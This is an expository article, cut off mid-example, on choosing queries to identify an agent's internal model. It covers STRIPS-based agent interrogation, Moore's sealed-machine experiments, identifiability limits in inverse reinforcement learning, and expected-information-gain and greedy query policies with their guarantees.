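# Choosing questions to identify an agent's internal model

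## The problem: learning an agent's model by asking it questions

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts, such as a planning program, a delivery robot or a language model that carries out tasks. Its internal model is the set of rules by which it acts or predicts, including what it can do, under which conditions and with what results. A person who cannot look inside an agent can still question it by giving it instructions and infer its rules from the results. The hard part is choosing the instructions, because some reveal nothing new and there are far too many to try them all. A method therefore has to choose each question based on the earlier answers and recognise when it can stop.

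Users face this problem because they seldom build the systems they use. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) gives the example of a user who is unsure whether a robot can deliver groceries properly. The user could ask a human courier whether they would pick up orders for several people, or carry chilled food in an ordinary bag. In summer, a yes to the second question would be a warning. The robot's software may be unavailable to the user or too hard to read, and learning may have changed it since the robot left the factory. But the robot does accept instructions, and developers already test such systems in simulators. The paper therefore places an assessment program between the user and the robot. The program gives the robot a short plan to carry out in the simulator and records the outcome. After enough rounds, it returns a description of the robot in terms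 that the user chose beforehand.

The scheme deliberately requires little of the robot. *Data-Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, a 2024 Arizona State University dissertation, sets four requirements for assessment by an outside party. The description of the system must be accurate and in language the user understands. The method must work for many types of system, and it must not make complex demands on the system, because manufacturers might otherwise refuse to support it.

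### The interrogation task

In Verma and colleagues' formal version of this set-up, a query consists of a starting state and a plan. For example, the truck and the package might both start at location 1, and the plan might be to load the package, drive to location 2, and unload. The response gives the number of steps the agent completed before one failed and the state it ended up in. If the agent loaded the package but could not drive, the response would be "one step; the package is in the truck, and the truck is at location 1".

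The task has three parts besides the class of permitted queries. The agent has a true model, which the questioner does not know. The user supplies a vocabulary of facts, each with a test for whether it holds in a given simulator state. The agent supplies its instruction set, which consists of the names of its actions and the kinds of object each one applies to. The goal is to reconstruct the true model using those facts and action names.

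The questioner keeps a set of candidate models, those that fit every response so far. The set starts with every model the vocabulary can express. After each response, the questioner removes the candidates that predicted a different one.

An interrogation policy decides what happens next. Let Θ be the set of possible responses, Θ* the set of finite sequences of responses, and Q the set of permitted queries. The policy is then a function

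Θ* → Q ∪ {Stop}

which maps the responses so far to the next query or to the decision to stop. The empty sequence yields the opening query, and a policy that has once reached Stop stays there. Nobody has to write the whole function down in advance: the assessment program computes each value when it needs it. A fixed questionnaire also fits the definition, as the special case in which the content of the responses makes no difference to the next query.

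The definition doesn't limit the number of queries, so a policy that finishes after twenty queries and one that finishes after twenty million both qualify. Comparisons between policies therefore need a query budget, which is a limit on the number of queries or on their total cost.

Experimenters also need to measure identification accuracy, which is how close the learned model is to the agent's own. Verma and colleagues count entries, each of which records how one fact figures in the conditions or results of one action. Accuracy is the number of entries learned correctly divided by the number in the agent's true model. This works when the true model exists in the same notation as the learned one. For agents without such a model, Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023) compare predictions instead in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*.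 Over a set of test cases, they average the absolute difference between the agent's probability of reaching an outcome and the probability in the learned model. Experimenters can compute such figures because they know the agent's true model. A user in the field doesn't, but can use the number of entries already settled as a running estimate.

### Preconditions, effects and the number of possible models

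The model to recover has the form of STRIPS, a planning notation that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971. A STRIPS model describes each action by its preconditions, the facts that must be true or false before the action can run, and its effects, the facts that become true or false when it does. All other facts stay as they were. The delivery agent has an action load_truck, which takes a package, a truck and a location:

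| load_truck (package, truck, location) | |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | the truck is at the location; the package is at the location |
| Effects | the package is in the truck; the package is no longer at the location |

The agent's response to a short query can rule out a candidate model. For example, the questioner has the agent load the same package into the same truck at the same location twice in a row. The agent completes the first step and fails at the second, with the package in the truck. A candidate model that omits the effect of loading on the package's original location, so that the package is still there afterward, wrongly predicts that both steps succeed.

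To count the candidate models, consider one fact and one action. The fact can appear as true, appear as false or be absent in the preconditions, and the effects offer the same three options, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) rules out two of these as redundant because the effect repeats the precondition. For example, if an action already requires the package to be at the location, adding the effect that the package is at the location changes nothing. The same holds for a fact that is false in both places. Each fact can take any of the remaining seven combinations in each action independently, so *F* facts and *A* actions allow 7^(F×A) models. Two actions and five facts give 7^10 = 282,475,249. Logistics, a standard test problem with trucks and packages, has 18 facts and 6 actions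 by the paper's count, which gives 7^108, or about 10^91, models.

There are too many candidates to test one at a time, and too many possible queries to ask them all. Even in the toy case, five facts give 2^5 = 32 conceivable starting states and two actions give 14 plans of one to three steps, which makes 448 queries. Each additional fact doubles the number of states, and adding a step to a plan multiplies the number of possible plans by the number of actions. Verma, Karia and Srivastava note that even scoring every query to pick the most informative one becomes infeasible.

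Another approach is to ask the agent directly about each entry, such as whether the package being at the location is a precondition of loading. In the toy case this takes only 20 questions, one for each fact in each of the two lists of each action. Verma and colleagues reject this approach, arguing that it scales badly and that an agent that runs in a simulator may not know its own preconditions and effects. The scaling objection is weaker, because the worst case for their own Agent Interrogation Algorithm, which discards whole families of models at a time, also grows with the number of facts times the number of actions. The second objection is serious, because an agent can load trucks competently without having any list of the conditions under which loading works.

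Verma and Srivastava (2021), in *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions*, consider a query that again gives a starting state and a plan, but requires the agent to name the preconditions of the step that failed. Two such queries per action would be enough, one in a state where the action is sure to fail and one where it succeeds. However, an agent that does not know its own rules would have to try the action in every possible state before it could reply, whereas answering a query about a plan's outcome never takes more steps than the plan contains. An outside assessor has to work with agents as they are, so the query about outcomes is the realistic choice, even though its responses take more work to interpret.

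### Neighbouring tasks

An observer could fit a model to records of the agent's ordinary work instead of questioning it, but those records don't distinguish what the agent needs from what happened to be present. In an example from Verma and Srivastava, a delivery agent has only ever met blue crates, and a learner working from its records may conclude that a crate must be blue before the agent can deliver it. A questioner can test this by putting a red crate in the starting state. Records can also be incomplete. If every recorded trip stays inside one city, they don't show whether the truck can drive to another. Some passive methods try to avoid errors like the blue-crate one by removing from the preconditions every fact that no action ever changes, but this fails if the agent has an action that repaints things.

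Passive learning is still its own research field, as *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information About Actions* (2026) illustrates, and it doesn't require permission to give the agent orders. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities* combines passive learning with queries. Its program first records the agent working on random tasks, drafts partial descriptions from those records, and then uses queries to fill in the conditions it could not determine from the records.

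Researchers with access to an agent's internals can try to read its model directly. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that a sufficiently capable and general goal-directed agent must encode a model of its world in its activations, the signals inside its network, because its behaviour is a function of them. Outside assessors often lack access to these internals. A simulator interface avoids this problem by letting developers submit their product for assessment while keeping its software private.

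A benchmark doesn't need access to an agent's internals either, but it yields only a score. Suppose a robot completes 90 of 100 test deliveries. Users can compare that score with other robots' scores, but someone with a chilled order wants to know what the ten failures had in common, which they can learn from a list of preconditions.

The most closely related field is active learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program chooses which examples to have labeled, often using a statistical measure of information. Active learning usually deals with single-step decisions, such as assigning a picture to a category. Verma and colleagues point out that a program questioning a planning agent has to choose among all possible plans, so the usual way of scoring the options doesn't work. They add that the learned model has to predict the results of whole sequences of actions.

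### Two senses of "internal model"

The phrase "internal model" covers two things that can come apart, and the methods for finding them differ.

A capability model describes what an agent can do. It is accurate if it matches the agent's behaviour, even if the agent contains no copy of it. The robot in *Autonomous Capability Assessment* only has to act in an environment or a simulator, without access to the rules that govern the results. In *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025) learn capability models of systems that people use to make sequences of decisions, such as foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind current chatbots. The learned models list the system's capabilities, the conditions for each, and the probability of each possible outcome.

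Such a description can be fine or coarse. In a video game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*, the agent's basic actions are keystrokes, and a user learns almost nothing from a list of them. A description such as "If the monster is alive and next to the player, the player can defeat it" is far more useful. This capability depends on the agent's planning software as well as the game, so an update can change it while the keystrokes stay the same. *User-Aligned Autonomous Capability Assessment of Black-Box AI Systems* (Verma and Srivastava, 2024) reports a study with two groups of 54 users. Those who saw capabilities worked out the agent's plans faster and more accurately than those who saw basic actions.

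A world model, by contrast, is what the agent believes about its surroundings. Researchers use the term loosely, for anything from a learned simulator to a video generator. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a world model may include knowledge of the structure of environments, how their states evolve, the consequences of actions, and the relations between observations, actions and outcomes.

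Suppose a robot's planner predicts that a package will end up in the truck, but the robot's worn gripper drops it. A correct capability model records that loading fails, while an accurate account of the robot's world model must include its mistaken prediction that loading succeeds. Which of the two a questioner recovers depends on the form of the query. Running a plan in an external simulator shows what the agent can do there. But an agent with a built-in simulator could also say what it thinks would happen if it followed the plan, and Verma and colleagues observe that the learned model would then reflect the agent's assessment of itself.

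### Assumptions of the simplest case

The delivery robot is an easy subject because its questioner may assume several things that do not hold of agents in general.

The agent must stay fixed during and after the questioning. Otherwise, its earlier responses may no longer describe it. Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022), in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, study agents that have drifted from a known earlier model through learning, adaptation or other changes after deployment. They use the old model and a few new observations to decide what to ask again. They find that the amount of questioning needed is proportional to the drift and well below what starting over would require.

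Actions are deterministic, and the questioner sees the whole state. Loading a given package in a given situation always has the same result, so one response that contradicts a candidate model is enough to rule it out. If outcomes were random, one failure would not be enough, because it could be due to chance.

The simplest case assumes that responses are truthful. Eliminating a candidate model relies on this assumption, so one false response can eliminate the true model. In the delivery case, responses come from the simulator rather than the agent's own reports, so the agent cannot misreport, but a bug in the simulator would still carry over into the learned model. The simplest case also assumes that the agent does not behave differently when it is being tested.

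Finally, the vocabulary must be adequate. The agent's rules must be expressible with the user's facts, in preconditions joined by "and", which excludes a rule that a robot needs either a free gripper or a free forklift. The definitions of the facts can also be too loose. One natural definition of "block *a* is on block *b*" in a simulator is that *a* has the same horizontal position as *b* and is higher, but a block hanging in mid-air above *b* also satisfies this. A missing fact is a more serious problem. The café robot that Verma, Karia and Srivastava use as their example can pick up an item only if its battery has charge. If the user's vocabulary had no term for charge, the robot would pick up the can on one occasion and fail on another in what looked like the same state, and no STRIPS model built from the remaining facts could fit both responses.

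## Which models an agent's answers can tell apart

An interrogation policy can separate two candidate models only if they disagree about some query that it may ask. Verma and colleagues make this precise by treating a query Q as a function from models to responses, where Q(M) is the response that model M predicts. Q is a distinguishing query for the models M and N if

Q(M) ≠ Q(N)

Two models M and N are functionally equivalent if Q(M) = Q(N) for every permitted query Q. Any response that rules out one also rules out the other, so the Agent Interrogation Algorithm keeps both when it encounters such a pair. Verma and colleagues prove that the algorithm always stops and that every model it returns is functionally equivalent to the agent's own.

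Whether two models are equivalent depends on the queries. For example, the correct model of load_truck (the "moving" model) has the same preconditions as the faulty version that also leaves the package at its original location (the "copying" model). If the agent reports only how many steps it completed, no one-step plan can tell them apart, but a plan that loads the same package twice can.

| Query, starting with truck and package at the location | Moving model predicts | Copying model predicts |
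|---|---|---|
| Load once; agent reports steps completed | 1 | 1 |
| Load twice; agent reports steps completed | 1 | 2 |
| Load once; agent also reports the final state | package in truck only | package in truck and at location |

The bottom row shows that a fuller report can substitute for a longer plan. New starting states can also help. For example, starting with a red crate tests whether a delivery agent needs its crates to be blue. Adding queries can split a group of equivalent models, but it cannot merge models that the questioner could already tell apart.

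The same holds for simpler machines. *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022) discusses two machines from the work of the computer scientist Robin Milner that differ inside but look identical to an experimenter. The paper attributes this to the machines' output, which shows only whether they accept a sequence of inputs. Similarly, suppose one drinks machine lets the customer choose tea or coffee after paying, while another picks a drink at random when the coin drops. Both can produce "coin, tea" and "coin, coffee", so a list of possible sequences doesn't separate them. An experimenter can tell them apart by checking which buttons work after the coin drops.

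### Moore's experiments on sealed machines

Edward Moore founded this line of study with *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). His machines have a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine to its next state, and the experimenter sees only the inputs and outputs. Moore asked whether an experimenter could identify an unknown machine, and whether they could work out the state of a machine whose design they already knew.

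Moore showed that for any finite experiment on any machine, some different machine would have produced the same outputs, although a further experiment could tell the two apart. For example, a combination lock behaves like a box that never opens until someone enters the right sequence, and that sequence could always be longer than the experiment. The experimenter therefore needs to know an upper limit on the number of states and that the machine can get from any state to any other. Moore showed that the experimenter can then identify the machine up to equivalence.

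Identifying a machine can still take a very large number of tests. Yannakakis's *Testing, Optimization, and Games* gives the example of Moore's lock, which has d^(n−1) possible combinations for d inputs and n states. A lock with ten digits and five states has a four-digit code, so the tester may have to try 10,000 codes. When checking a machine against its specification, allowing for k extra states multiplies the work by d^k, so two extra states multiply it by 100 if there are ten inputs. Learning methods avoid this exponential search if a teacher can confirm or refute a guessed machine.

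Moore also found that performing one experiment can make another impossible, even when the experimenter has the full diagram. The following device has two buttons and a lamp, and the experimenter wants to know which state it started in.

| Starting state | Press A | Press B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp stays dark; go to state 1 | lamp lights; go to state 2 |
| 2 | lamp stays dark; go to state 1 | lamp stays dark; go to state 3 |
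| 3 | lamp lights; go to state 2 | lamp stays dark; go to state 3 |

For each pair of states, at least one button separates them. B separates 1 from 2, A separates 2 from 3, and either separates 1 from 3. But if the experimenter presses A first and the lamp stays dark, the device is now in state 1 whether it started in state 1 or state 2, and no later press can reveal which. Pressing B first can similarly make it impossible to tell whether the device started in state 2 or state 3. Moore compared this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

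The current state is easier to find than the starting state. After one press of A, a dark lamp means the device is in state 1 and a lit lamp means it is in state 2. Moore proved that for any machine with n states, all distinguishable in pairs, some experiment of length n(n−1)/2 reveals the machine's final state. With two copies of the device in the same starting state, the experimenter could find that starting state by pressing A on one and B on the other. An assessor who can reset a simulator has the same advantage, because each query starts afresh, but a person can't be reset after answering a question.

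### Adaptive distinguishing sequences

A small change to the device makes its starting state identifiable. Suppose pressing A in state 2 leads to state 3 instead of state 1, with the lamp still dark. The experimenter presses A, and if the lamp lights, the device started in state 3. If it stays dark, the experimenter presses B. If the lamp then lights, the device started in state 1; otherwise, it started in state 2.

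This procedure, called an adaptive distinguishing sequence, is a decision tree in which each output determines the next input or ends the test, and each end point corresponds to one starting state. A questioner who knows an agent's rules can use it to find the agent's starting state. If two starting states are still possible, the next input must not lead both to the same new state with the same output. Every possible first input to the original device does this to some pair of states, so the device has no distinguishing sequence.

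*Testing finite-state machines* (Lee and Yannakakis, 1994) compares adaptive tests with preset ones, which fix all inputs in advance. Deciding whether a machine has a preset distinguishing sequence is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient general method is known. Some machines have preset sequences only of exponential length. Lee and Yannakakis found an algorithm that decides in polynomial time whether a machine has an adaptive distinguishing sequence. Yannakakis adds in his lecture that, if one exists, it needs at most on the order of n² inputs for a machine with n states.

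These results show how much a questioner can gain by using earlier responses, but they do not remove Moore's obstacle. In *Incomplete Distinguishing Sequences for Finite State Machines*, Hierons and Türker look for the best substitute when a machine has no distinguishing sequence. One can find either the largest set of states that a single test can separate or the smallest collection of tests that together separate all the states. Running a collection of tests requires a way to return the machine to its starting state between them.

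### Perfect answers and the inner model

Suppose an agent responds to every permitted query truthfully and without error. There is still an argument that its inner model remains open:

1. The responses record only behaviour, meaning what the agent does from each starting state under each plan.
2. Agents with different inner models can behave identically. One delivery robot might work out its routes from a map, while another looks up the same routes in a table that its maker compiled in advance.
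3. An interrogation policy has only the responses to go on, so it cannot select between the two robots.

The conclusion follows by induction. Both robots get the same first query and give the same response, so they get the same next query, and so on until the policy stops and returns the same result for both. This holds for any two agents that match on every permitted query, though two particular agents may turn out not to match. For example, a table of every route in a large city might not fit in the robot's memory, and a long enough interrogation would then find a missing route and tell the two robots apart.

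An equivalent model by definition predicts everything that the allowed queries cover, so a user who wants only a capability model needs nothing more. Outside that range, its predictions can be badly wrong. If the simulator cannot close a road, the map robot and the table robot look the same. When the city closes a bridge, the map robot can find another route, while the table robot drives up to the barrier. Likewise, someone who tested load_truck only with one-step plans and step counts might pick the copying model and wrongly expect the robot to load the same package twice.

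With added assumptions, a questioner can predict answers to queries it hasn't asked. When actions are deterministic and the agent reports the full state, the results of single steps determine the result of every longer plan, because each step starts where the previous one ended. A questioner could then predict the result of a robot's forty-step delivery without asking for one. This stops working if the robot's gripper weakens with use and the reported state omits the gripper's condition.

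### Goals and ways of planning

Goals are a particularly hard case, because people usually infer an agent's goals to predict or assist it in new situations. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes what an agent does and infers its reward function, which assigns a number to how much the agent values each action in each state. Different reward functions can explain the same behavior. For example, a courier might always take the river road because it is short or because they like the view.

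If the courier plans perfectly, better queries can help. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity, one caused by the notation and the other by too few experiments. The first kind is harmless. For example, doubling all rewards never changes which action is best, so no experiment can detect it. An observer can remove the second kind by choosing the right environments. For the courier, a town where the river road is the longer route would be enough.

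Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption of perfect planning. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all of the agent's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour π, and any pair with

p(R) = π

fits it. They prove that for every behaviour and every reward function, some planner makes the two fit. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. The observer can therefore attribute any goal at all to the courier by attributing suitable mistakes as well. Even a complete record of the courier's behaviour supports these three accounts:

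| Account | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Pure habit | zero for everything | ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour |
| Doing exactly as they please | 1 for each action the courier takes, 0 for all others | picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Constant self-defeat | −1 for each action the courier takes, 0 for all others | picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |

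The reversal behind the account of self-defeat works for any explanation. If an observer reverses both the sign of the reward and the planner's response to it, the predicted behaviour stays the same. A person who competently seeks company therefore looks just like one who wants to be alone and consistently gets it wrong. Observing the agent in more environments may not help, because the observer can explain each new observation by assuming a different planner.

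A program that acts on the inferred reward can do very badly if the inference is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how badly by regret, the gap between the value the program achieves under the true reward and the best value available. Using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever the program does, some reward function that fits the evidence gives it at least half of the greatest possible regret.

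Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann formalise simplicity as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. In any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, the three odd accounts of the courier are close to the simplest possible, and reversing the signs of an account barely changes its complexity. The claim that the sensible account is more complex than these is a conjecture with informal support. For instance, a full account of human bias would have to specify why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If the conjecture is wrong, the sensible account and the odd ones, including its own reversal, are about equally simple, so the observer still can't choose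 between them.

One objection is that people regularly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and infer that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, because the assumptions concern what counts as approximately rational and which rewards are likely. An observer who asked the courier directly would still need them, because the reply is more behaviour to interpret, and people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

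Economists have long made strong assumptions of this kind. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods that recover rewards when the observer knows the agent's beliefs and how much it discounts the future, and also fixes the reward of one reference action or restricts the form of the reward function. For example, an agent with 3 actions in each of 10 states has 30 unknown rewards. Suppose it chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value. The frequencies of the three actions in a state then reveal the differences between their values, which gives two independent numbers per state, or 20 in total. Setting the reward of the reference action, such as waiting, to zero in all 10 states supplies the other 10.

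This result depends on how the agent is assumed to plan, including how it discounts future rewards. Standard models use exponential discounting, in which each further period of delay reduces a reward's value by the same factor. Evidence from the behavioural sciences suggests that hyperbolic discounting, in which early delays weigh more heavily than later ones, describes people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the behaviour of agents that discount hyperbolically generally doesn't reveal enough about their reward to determine which course of action would be best for them.

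A questioner could ask the agent to compare options instead of watching it act. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) examines whether an infinite, exhaustive set of comparisons would be enough to recover a reward function that leads to the same optimal behaviour as the true one. The answer depends on the assumed link between rewards and stated preferences, so the questioner still needs a theory of how the agent arrives at its responses. This is less of a problem when the questioner can assign the agent's goal, as in methods that extract an agent's model of the world from its choices.

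### A missing word in the vocabulary

The questioner's vocabulary limits the recovered model much as the class of queries does, because a questioner can't set up or record a difference they have no word for. Verma and colleagues' program has this problem temporarily while it builds its model. Suppose two draft models both require the truck to be at the location, but only one includes the effect that the package ends up in the truck. Neither draft mentions the package's location yet. To separate them, the program has the agent try to load a package with only the truck in place. The agent fails because the package is elsewhere, so the program can't discard either draft. It then looks for a state in which loading works and tests which of the additional facts matter. This succeeds because the vocabulary the user supplied includes a fact for the package's location.

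If the user's vocabulary leaves out a fact that affects what the agent can do, the result depends on how that fact varies in the tests. Suppose a robot can lift only light packages, and the vocabulary has no word for weight. If all the test packages are light, the recovered model fits every response but wrongly predicts that the robot can lift heavy packages too. If weight varies independently of everything the user can describe, no deterministic model fits all the responses, as with the café robot whose battery charge had no term in the vocabulary. A questioner who allows for chance might conclude that loading works 70% of the time.

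A missing word can also make an agent appear to have a memory. If each lift drains the battery, the next lift may succeed or fail depending on how many came before it. The battery's charge then acts like the hidden state in one of Moore's machines, and the questioner must infer it from the history of inputs.

An error is hardest to notice when the missing fact coincides with one that the user can describe. If all the heavy test packages happen to be red, the recovered model will include the precondition that a package must not be red. Contradictory responses would show the questioner that something is missing, but this model is consistent with every response. The questioner can reveal the mistake by asking about a red package that is not heavy, but not by asking more about the same packages.

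## Choosing the question with the highest expected information

A questioner usually has many distinguishing queries to choose from, and some would rule out far more candidate models than others. The questioner can't know the response to a query in advance. But each candidate model predicts a response, so the questioner can calculate how much each query would reveal on average and ask the one that would reveal the most.

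### Entropy and expected information gain

The calculation requires a probability P(m) for each candidate model m. The probabilities before the first query form the prior. Entropy measures how uncertain the questioner is about which model is right:

H = −Σ P(m) log₂ P(m)

The sum runs over all candidate models, and the entropy is in bits. If N models are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ N, so eight such models have an entropy of 3 bits. When only one model is left, the entropy is zero.

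Each response changes the probabilities. If the agent is deterministic, the questioner sets the probability of every model that predicted a different response to zero and scales up the others until they add up to 1. Let P(r) be the probability of response r before the questioner asks, and H(r) the entropy that remains after it. The expected information gain of a query Q is the current entropy minus the average entropy that will remain:

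EIG(Q) = H − Σ P(r) H(r)

In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Chan and Cotterell (2026) use this rule to recover a hidden computer program by choosing inputs and observing outputs. They trace the rule to 1956 work by the statistician Dennis Lindley.

Suppose eight models of a delivery robot are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 3 bits. If four models predict that the robot will succeed at a query and four that it will fail, either response leaves four models, or 2 bits, and the gain is 1 bit. Now suppose only one model predicts success. The robot then has a 1/8 chance of succeeding, which would leave no uncertainty, and a 7/8 chance of failing, which would leave seven models, or 2.81 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 7/8 × 2.81 = 2.46 bits, so the expected gain is only 0.54 bits. A questioner who can always split the models evenly needs three queries,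 while checking them one at a time takes 4.375 on average and may take seven.

The best query depends on the models' probabilities as well as their number. Suppose models A, B, C and D have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The questioner asks whether the model is A, then if necessary whether it is B, and then whether it is C. One question is enough half of the time, two are enough a quarter of the time, and otherwise it takes three, so the average is

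1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 3 = 1.75

If the first question splits the models into two pairs, identifying the model always takes two questions. Asking about A first is better because it divides the probability evenly and so gains one bit, whereas asking whether the model is A or B gains 0.81 bits. No policy of yes/no questions can average fewer than 1.75 questions, because the entropy of this prior is 1.75 bits and each answer removes at most one bit on average.

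The prior may be wrong. If the agent's model is D, the questioner who started with A needs three questions instead of two. But a bad prior only leads to extra questions, not a wrong conclusion, as long as the responses are reliable and the true model has a prior probability above zero.

### The fewest queries that could be enough

A simple count gives a limit that no interrogation policy can beat. If each query has K possible responses, then T queries can produce at most K^T different sequences of responses. The policy's conclusion depends only on the sequence it receives, so it needs at least one sequence for each of the N models it may have to identify. Therefore K^T must be at least N, which means that in the worst case

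T ≥ log N / log K

Functionally equivalent models count as one here.

The toy case of two actions and five facts has 7^10 = 282,475,249 models. This is slightly more than 2^28 = 268,435,456, so the questioner needs at least 29 yes/no questions. Logistics has 7^108 models and needs at least 304. If the agent knew its own rules, the questioner could ask it directly about each entry. In the toy case, this would take 20 questions with three possible answers each, close to the minimum of 18 for such questions.

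More detailed responses lower the limit. If the agent carries out a three-step plan and reports only how many steps it completed, there are four possible responses, and the toy case needs at least 15 queries. If it also reports the final state, there are up to 97 possible responses (one if the agent fails immediately, plus 3 × 32 combinations of steps and states), and the limit falls to five. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar example, in which the questioner has to work out an electronic circuit from its responses to chosen inputs. Each response gives the output of every gate, which can reveal much more than the final output alone.

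The tester may need far more queries than the lower limit, because the permitted queries may not split the models well. For Moore's lock, counting the 10,000 codes gives a lower limit of 14 attempts. But each failed attempt rules out only one code, so the tester may need 9,999.

Chan and Cotterell prove a limit in the other direction. Suppose that no response to any query the policy asks has a probability above 2^(−γ), so that every response is guaranteed to carry at least γ bits. Their program stops when one candidate has more than half of the total probability. If the true model has a prior probability p of at most 1/2, this takes at most

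⌊(1/γ) log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

queries, where the brackets mean rounding down. With eight equally likely models and even splits, γ is 1 and the formula gives three queries. For the lock, a failed attempt is almost certain at first, so γ is close to zero and the guarantee is worthless.

### Why the best policy is hard to compute

Choosing the query with the highest expected gain each time is a greedy rule, since it considers only the next response. A query that gains slightly less now may make more informative queries possible later. Suppose there are eight equally likely models, numbered 1 to 8. The questioner may ask whether the agent's model is in the range 1 to 4, whether it is in the range 1 to 3, and whether it is 4 or 5. They may also ask about models 1, 2, 6 and 7 individually.

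| Opening question | Gain | What follows | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it one of 1 to 4? | 1 bit | four models remain, and each later question can split off only one | 3.25 |
| Is it one of 1 to 3? | 0.95 bits | if not, "Is it 4 or 5?" splits the other five two to three | 3.125 |

The greedy rule picks the top row and does slightly worse. To find the better opening, the questioner has to compare whole policies. The best plan for the remaining questions depends on which models are still possible, so in principle the questioner needs a plan for every set of models that could remain. Eight models have 255 such sets, which is manageable, but 40 models have more than a trillion.

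Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that finding the policy with the lowest average number of queries is NP-complete, so no known method solves all cases efficiently. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, cite a result that it is also NP-hard to guarantee a policy whose average number of queries exceeds the minimum by a factor that grows more slowly than log N. For equally likely models, however, *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation* (2019) shows, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, that approximation within any factor that grows with N is not NP-hard.

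### What the greedy rule guarantees

The main guarantees concern generalised binary search, a close relative of information gain. It chooses the query that will rule out the most probability on average. Response r leaves models with a total probability of P(r) and rules out the rest, so the average is

1 − Σ P(r)²

Golovin and colleagues describe this rule as equivalent to information gain when responses contain no errors. This is true for yes/no questions, where both rules pick the most even split, but not for questions with more possible responses. With ten equally likely models, for example, a question that splits them 5–5 rules out five on average and gains 1 bit, while one that splits them 7–1–1–1 rules out 4.8 on average but gains 1.36 bits.

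The guarantee for generalised binary search is that its average number of queries exceeds the best possible average by at most a factor of order log(1/p), where p is the prior probability of the least likely model. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, credit this result to papers from 1999 and 2004, and they look for the general property that makes such greedy rules work. Let Δ(Q | A) be the expected benefit of query Q after the set of responses A. The benefit is adaptive submodular if

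Δ(Q | A) ≥ Δ(Q | B)

whenever B contains all the responses in A and possibly more. In other words, a query never becomes more useful as the questioner learns more. The probability that a query rules out has this property. If a questioner's measure of benefit lacks it, a greedy rule may pass over a query that looks useless now but would be valuable after another response.

Golovin and Krause originally claimed that, under this property and a further condition, the greedy policy needs at most 1 + ln G times as many questions as the best policy. G is the total benefit the policy has to collect. For N equally likely models, G is N − 1, the number of wrong models to rule out. Nan and Saligrama (2017), in *Comments on the proof of adaptive submodular function minimization*, gave an example showing that a critical step in the proof was wrong, and in their corrected version Golovin and Krause claim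 only the square of that factor. *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) then proved a logarithmic factor with small additive terms. According to *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024), the best general result is the factor 4(1 + ln G) from *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2022).

For the 7^10 models of the toy case, the squared factor is about 419 and the 2022 factor about 82. Neither number is useful for planning a query budget, because both cover the worst possible combination of models and queries. In the eight-model example, the greedy rule needed only 4% more questions than the better policy. For equally likely models, *A Tight Analysis of Greedy* proves a stronger guarantee, with a factor of order log N / log C, where C is the best possible average number of queries. It also shows that this is the best factor one can prove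 for the greedy rule.

### When the user needs only part of the model

These guarantees assume that the questioner wants to identify the whole model, but users often need to know only one thing about an agent. Suppose 100 models of a delivery robot are equally likely, and in just one of them the robot leaves chilled food in the sun. Each query checks for one model. A user who cares only about chilled food needs only one query, the one that checks for that model. Generalised binary search scores all 100 queries equally, because each separates one model from the other 99, so it may leave that query until last. Golovin and colleagues use this construction to show that, with n models, the rule can take about n/2 queries on average when one would be enough.

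Measuring information about the user's question instead of the whole model fixes the problem in this example. Checking for the dangerous model then gains 0.08 bits, which is all the uncertainty about that question, while any other query gains about 0.0001. But Golovin and colleagues show that this version can also fail badly. Their second construction is like a robot with one of 1,024 possible faults and ten lamps that display the fault's number in binary. The user doesn't know whether a lit lamp means 1 or 0. One query reveals the convention, ten others each reveal one lamp, and the rest each test for a single fault.

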